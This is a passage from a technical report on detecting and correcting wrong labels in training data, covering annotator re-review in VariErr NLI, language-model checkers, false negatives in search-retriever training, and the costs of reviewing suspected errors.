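| Clear, and matches the score | 77% | 36% | 91% | 44% |
| Unclear | 17% | 39% | 8% | 37% |
| Clear, but opposite to the score | 6% | 25% | 1% | 20% |

Martins and colleagues call the reviews in the last two rows "hard", which covers 64% of the misclassified critics' reviews and 56% of the users'. In this report's terms, most of the unclear reviews are ambiguous examples. The hard examples that retraining is meant to find are in the first row, and make up about 40% of the misclassified reviews. Some weigh good points against bad ones in a way people can follow, and others use irony people recognise. A newer model would probably get more of these right.

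The last row shows why the choice of evidence matters. The review has a positive score, but its text reads "Thoroughly predictable from start to finish." An annotator who sees only the text would call the label wrong, while Martins and colleagues trust the score and call the review hard. They suggest that a critic who likes a much-praised film may spend the review explaining why it falls short of a perfect score. Metacritic shows only a short summary of each critic's review, so the full text might resolve the contradiction.

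Whether the label is wrong also depends on the task. The score is the better guide to whether the writer liked the film, while the annotators are the better guide to how the text sounds to a reader.

### Annotators who explain and reconsider

When no star rating exists, the annotators' reasons can serve as evidence. For *VariErr NLI*, four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs from MultiNLI. They could give a pair more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

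In one pair, the first sentence gives a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and in the second, the price can be as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no upper limit, and both stood by their reasons. One chose "entailment" and another chose "contradiction", but each later rejected their own explanation. "Entailment" and "contradiction" therefore count as errors, although two other annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction".

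The 500 pairs initially had 878 distinct labels, of which 129 were found to be errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement remained after the check. Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well different methods could rank the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision is the share of errors among the labels ranked up to and including each true error, averaged over all the true errors.

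| Basis of the ranking | Used the explanations? | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 14.7 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 17.6 | 21 |
| Mean probability during training | No | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | No | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | No | 40.8 | 42 |
| Judgements of the other three annotators | Yes | 46.5 | 47 |

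The mean probability, the measure behind dataset cartography, was only modestly better than chance on these natural errors. GPT-4 found almost as many errors in its top 100 as the human judges did, but its ranking was worse overall. It also had access to the explanations, which real datasets rarely include. The best result, 50.4, came from ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties by mean probability. Training dynamics that are weak on their own can therefore still add useful information to human votes.

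The human score of 46.5 measures how well three people predict whether a fourth will withdraw a label. It isn't a ceiling, and people may keep wrong labels or withdraw defensible ones. Annotators' reasons don't always settle which label is right either. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations into eight types of reasoning and found that some annotators gave similar reasons but chose different labels. For instance, two people may both note that the first sentence doesn't mention something, but one chooses "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They read the text the same way but draw the line between the labels in different places, which is a problem to address in the annotation instructions.

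### Newer models on the same data

In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) replaced the people in both rounds with language models. A model writes explanations for every label it can justify, then scores how well each explanation supports its label. The models justified nearly all three labels for each pair, while the human annotators justified an average of 1.76. A fluent justification from a language model is therefore poor evidence that a label is right.

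The scoring step removed some of the excess. In the best setting, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored its own explanations together with those of three other models and reached an average precision of 26.8. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters reached at most 18.8, and the two models with 7 or 8 billion were close to chance. GPT-4 reached 31.3, but it had judged the annotators' own explanations, so its score isn't directly comparable. All four models date from 2024, so these results don't show what current models can do.

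Zuo and colleagues also removed the suspected errors and trained classifiers on the remaining labels. They used KL divergence to compare the classifiers' predictions with the votes of 100 crowd workers on other sentence pairs. A lower divergence means that the predicted shares for the three labels are closer to the votes.

| Training labels | BERT, F1 | BERT, KL | RoBERTa, F1 | RoBERTa, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
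| All first-round labels | 58.4 | 0.170 | 62.5 | 0.167 |
| Without labels the annotators withdrew | 55.0 | 0.251 | 61.3 | 0.247 |
| Without labels Llama 3.3 flagged | 61.0 | 0.192 | 67.6 | 0.181 |

Removing the labels that Llama flagged raised the F1 score but moved the predicted shares further from the crowd's votes. Removing the labels that people had withdrawn made both measures worse. One possible reason is that a pair with fewer labels gives the classifier a more one-sided target than the crowd's votes would. The crowd's votes also did not go through a second round, so they probably include some mistakes. If so, this test partly penalises a classifier for not reproducing those mistakes.

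### False negatives in search training

Search engines provide the largest test of relabelling. Engineers train a retriever, the model that finds passages for a query, on queries paired with relevant and irrelevant passages. A "hard negative" is a passage that looks relevant but is labelled irrelevant. Engineers usually find hard negatives by running a search and taking highly ranked passages that nobody has marked as relevant. This method also selects a model's apparent errors, so it also picks up passages whose labels are wrong. In MS MARCO, a widely used dataset, the assessors saw only a few passages per query, so many unmarked passages are false negatives, meaning that they are relevant but treated as irrelevant.

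*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*) used two language models to find false negatives, which are relevant passages wrongly labelled as irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper model, compared each query's hard negatives with its known relevant passages. GPT-4o then rechecked every query for which GPT-4o-mini had flagged a passage. In MS MARCO, the paper's table shows at least one false negative for 67% of the training queries, although its text gives a maximum of 56%. The share was about 33% in Natural Questions and 3% in a dataset of scientific papers.

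They compared three ways of using this information: discarding every affected query with all its passages, discarding only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as relevant. The scores below are out of 100 and are higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. People built the search tests in BEIR, and language models generated those in AIR-Bench.

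| Treatment | Small retriever, BEIR | Small retriever, AIR-Bench | Large retriever, BEIR | Large retriever, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 36.8 | 50.4 | 34.8 |
| Discard affected queries | 50.6 | 36.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Discard false negatives | 51.1 | 37.4 | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| Relabel as relevant | 51.5 | 38.6 | 51.8 | 36.5 |

Relabelling raised scores by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR and 1.7 to 1.8 on AIR-Bench, and it beat discarding in every comparison. For the small retriever, a single dataset, Robust04, accounts for about half of the improvement on BEIR, while the score on a test of climate claims fell by 2.4 points. The gain on AIR-Bench may be larger partly because the models that wrote the tests and the models that relabelled the data make similar judgements, though nobody has tested this.

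Thakur and colleagues had three people judge 670 pairs of queries and hard negatives without seeing the models' answers. The people's agreement with the models, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.39 for GPT-4o. If the people and the model each labeled half of the passages relevant, a kappa of 0.39 would mean that they agreed on about 70% of them. That agreement is modest but better than that of the original labels. These passages had all been labeled irrelevant, which gives a kappa of exactly 0. An imperfect checker can therefore improve the data. GPT-4o's mistakes include labeling a passage about *Food & Wine* relevant to a query that asked which of two other magazines is about food.

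In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) relabel negatives that are clearly wrong and drop doubtful ones. An open language model copies the sentence that best answers the query from each passage, if there is one, and then ranks these sentences. The method relabels a passage as relevant if its sentence ranks above the one from the original relevant passage. It drops lower-ranked passages that contain a partial answer and keeps passages without an answer as negatives. With a large retriever, the BEIR score was 54.6 without changes, 54.7 with dropping alone, 55.1 with relabelling alone and 55.4 with both.

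With a small retriever, they report 50.8 with neither change and 52.1 with both. Their figures for relabelling alone are doubtful, because all sixteen match the scores Thakur and colleagues had published for discarding the false negatives GPT-4o-mini flagged. This is probably a copying mistake.

The quality of the checker mattered more than the choice between dropping and relabelling. With Qwen3-32B as the checker, the small retriever improved by 1.3 points, but with Qwen3-8B it fell 0.7 points below the untreated baseline. The smaller model relabelled 31% of hard negatives as relevant and dropped 39%, compared with 16% and 22% for the larger one. Yet their agreement with people was similar, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.37. Moderate agreement doesn't guarantee that a checker will help, so a team should compare retrievers trained with and without its changes.

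### When the checker shares the labeller's errors

A checker can find only the errors that it doesn't make too. Suppose one language model labels 1,000 reviews as positive or negative and gets 100 wrong. A second model, which also gets 100 of the reviews wrong, then checks the labels. The table compares a checker whose errors are unrelated to the labeller's with one that repeats 80 of the labeller's errors.

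| | Unrelated errors | 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which the models agree | 820 | 960 |
| Wrong labels that the checker catches | 90 | 20 |
| Right labels that the checker disputes | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong labels that both models accept | 10 | 80 |

The checker with shared errors misses eight times as many mistakes, even though it agrees with 96% of the labels instead of 82%. High agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. Models are likely to share errors if they were trained on similar data, or if one was trained on the other's output.

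Thakur and colleagues offer indirect evidence from search. They tested whether six existing rerankers, models that reorder search results, could pick out the false negatives that GPT-4o had found. The best reranker identified only 53% of them on one of the four datasets and 64% on another. Thakur and colleagues suspect that the rerankers had been trained on the same faulty labels. Some of the apparent misses could also be GPT-4o's mistakes, since the rerankers were scored against its judgements.

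A checker can also make errors because of its instructions. Choi and colleagues tell their model to rank the original relevant passage above any answer that contradicts it. This protects the data when the original label is right. But Thakur and colleagues found a query about the founding of the National Hockey League whose "relevant" passage points to 1997, while a supposed negative gives the correct year, 1917. Under Choi and colleagues' rule, the correct passage would rank below the wrong one and drop out of the training data.

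The best protection is to have people check some of the labels that both models accept, as well as those in dispute. In the example above, a person who checked 50 accepted labels would find about four errors if the models shared their mistakes, and probably one or none if they didn't. The person needs better evidence than the models had, such as the star rating, because otherwise they may misread the same texts.

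### Drop, downweight, relabel or keep several labels

Once a label is under suspicion, the best action depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much damage a wrong label does. Suppose there are two possible labels, q is the probability that the recorded one is wrong, and training on a wrong label does h times as much harm as training on a right one does good. The expected benefits are

keep: (1 − q) − hq,

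drop: 0,

reverse: q − h(1 − q).

If h is 3, keeping the label is best when q is below 25%, reversing it is best when q is above 75%, and dropping the example is best in between. If right and wrong labels matter equally, h is 1 and dropping is never better than choosing the more probable label. This fits Choi and colleagues' design, which relabels the clear cases and drops the doubtful ones. About half of the inspected misclassified SNLI pairs had wrong labels, so keeping, dropping or changing all such pairs would waste or damage many examples.

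Downweighting is useful when q is uncertain. It reduces the harm from a wrong label without losing a rare correct example altogether, and an engineer can easily reverse it. The mildest version withholds only the extra weight that retraining would add, as Chen and colleagues did with outliers.

None of these actions suits an ambiguous example such as the review about four kettles in two years. If annotators split evenly over it, the training target can be 0.5 for each label. The loss is then

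−0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.5. Training then stops pushing the model once it reflects the split.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around this approach, with datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and natural language inference. Fifteen teams submitted systems that predict how a group of annotators will split or what each annotator will choose. The inference data are the first-round labels of *VariErr NLI*, including the 129 that annotators later withdrew, so a system can earn credit for predicting mistakes. Keeping several labels preserves valid disagreement, but someone still has to remove the errors first.

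### What it costs to review the error set

Careful annotation is slow. The four *VariErr NLI* annotators each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Together they spent 164 hours on 500 sentence pairs, or about 20 minutes per pair. At this rate, 10,000 texts would take 3,280 hours, and an error set of 715 texts would take about 235 hours.

Most doubtful labels don't need such a thorough procedure. The table assumes a quick check of 30 seconds per text and uses the earlier worked example, in which 200 of 10,000 texts have wrong labels.

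| Texts to review | Number | Hours | Wrong labels among them | Minutes per wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 10,000 | 83 | 200 | 25 |
| Error set of a partly trained model | 715 | 6 | 180 | 2 |
| Error set of a model that has learned the wrong labels as a rule | 579 | 5 | 4 | 72 |
| Random sample from outside that last error set | 300 | 2.5 | about 6 | 24 |

Reviewing only the error set finds 90% of the wrong labels with 7% of the work if the first model disagrees with most of them. But if the model has learned the pattern behind the wrong labels, the same review finds almost none, and the engineer could wrongly conclude that the data are clean. Reviewing the random sample as well takes another two and a half hours and guards against this mistake. If six mislabelled texts all contained "broke", the engineer would suspect the labelling program and could then search for the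 word and check every match.

Language models are cheap enough to check every label. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o cost $5 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in May 2025. At 300 input tokens and 100 output tokens per review, checking all 10,000 reviews would have cost about $35. People can then spend their time on the labels that differ from the model's, a sample of those that match, and groups such as the 40 kettle reviews, where only outside evidence can show which labels are right.
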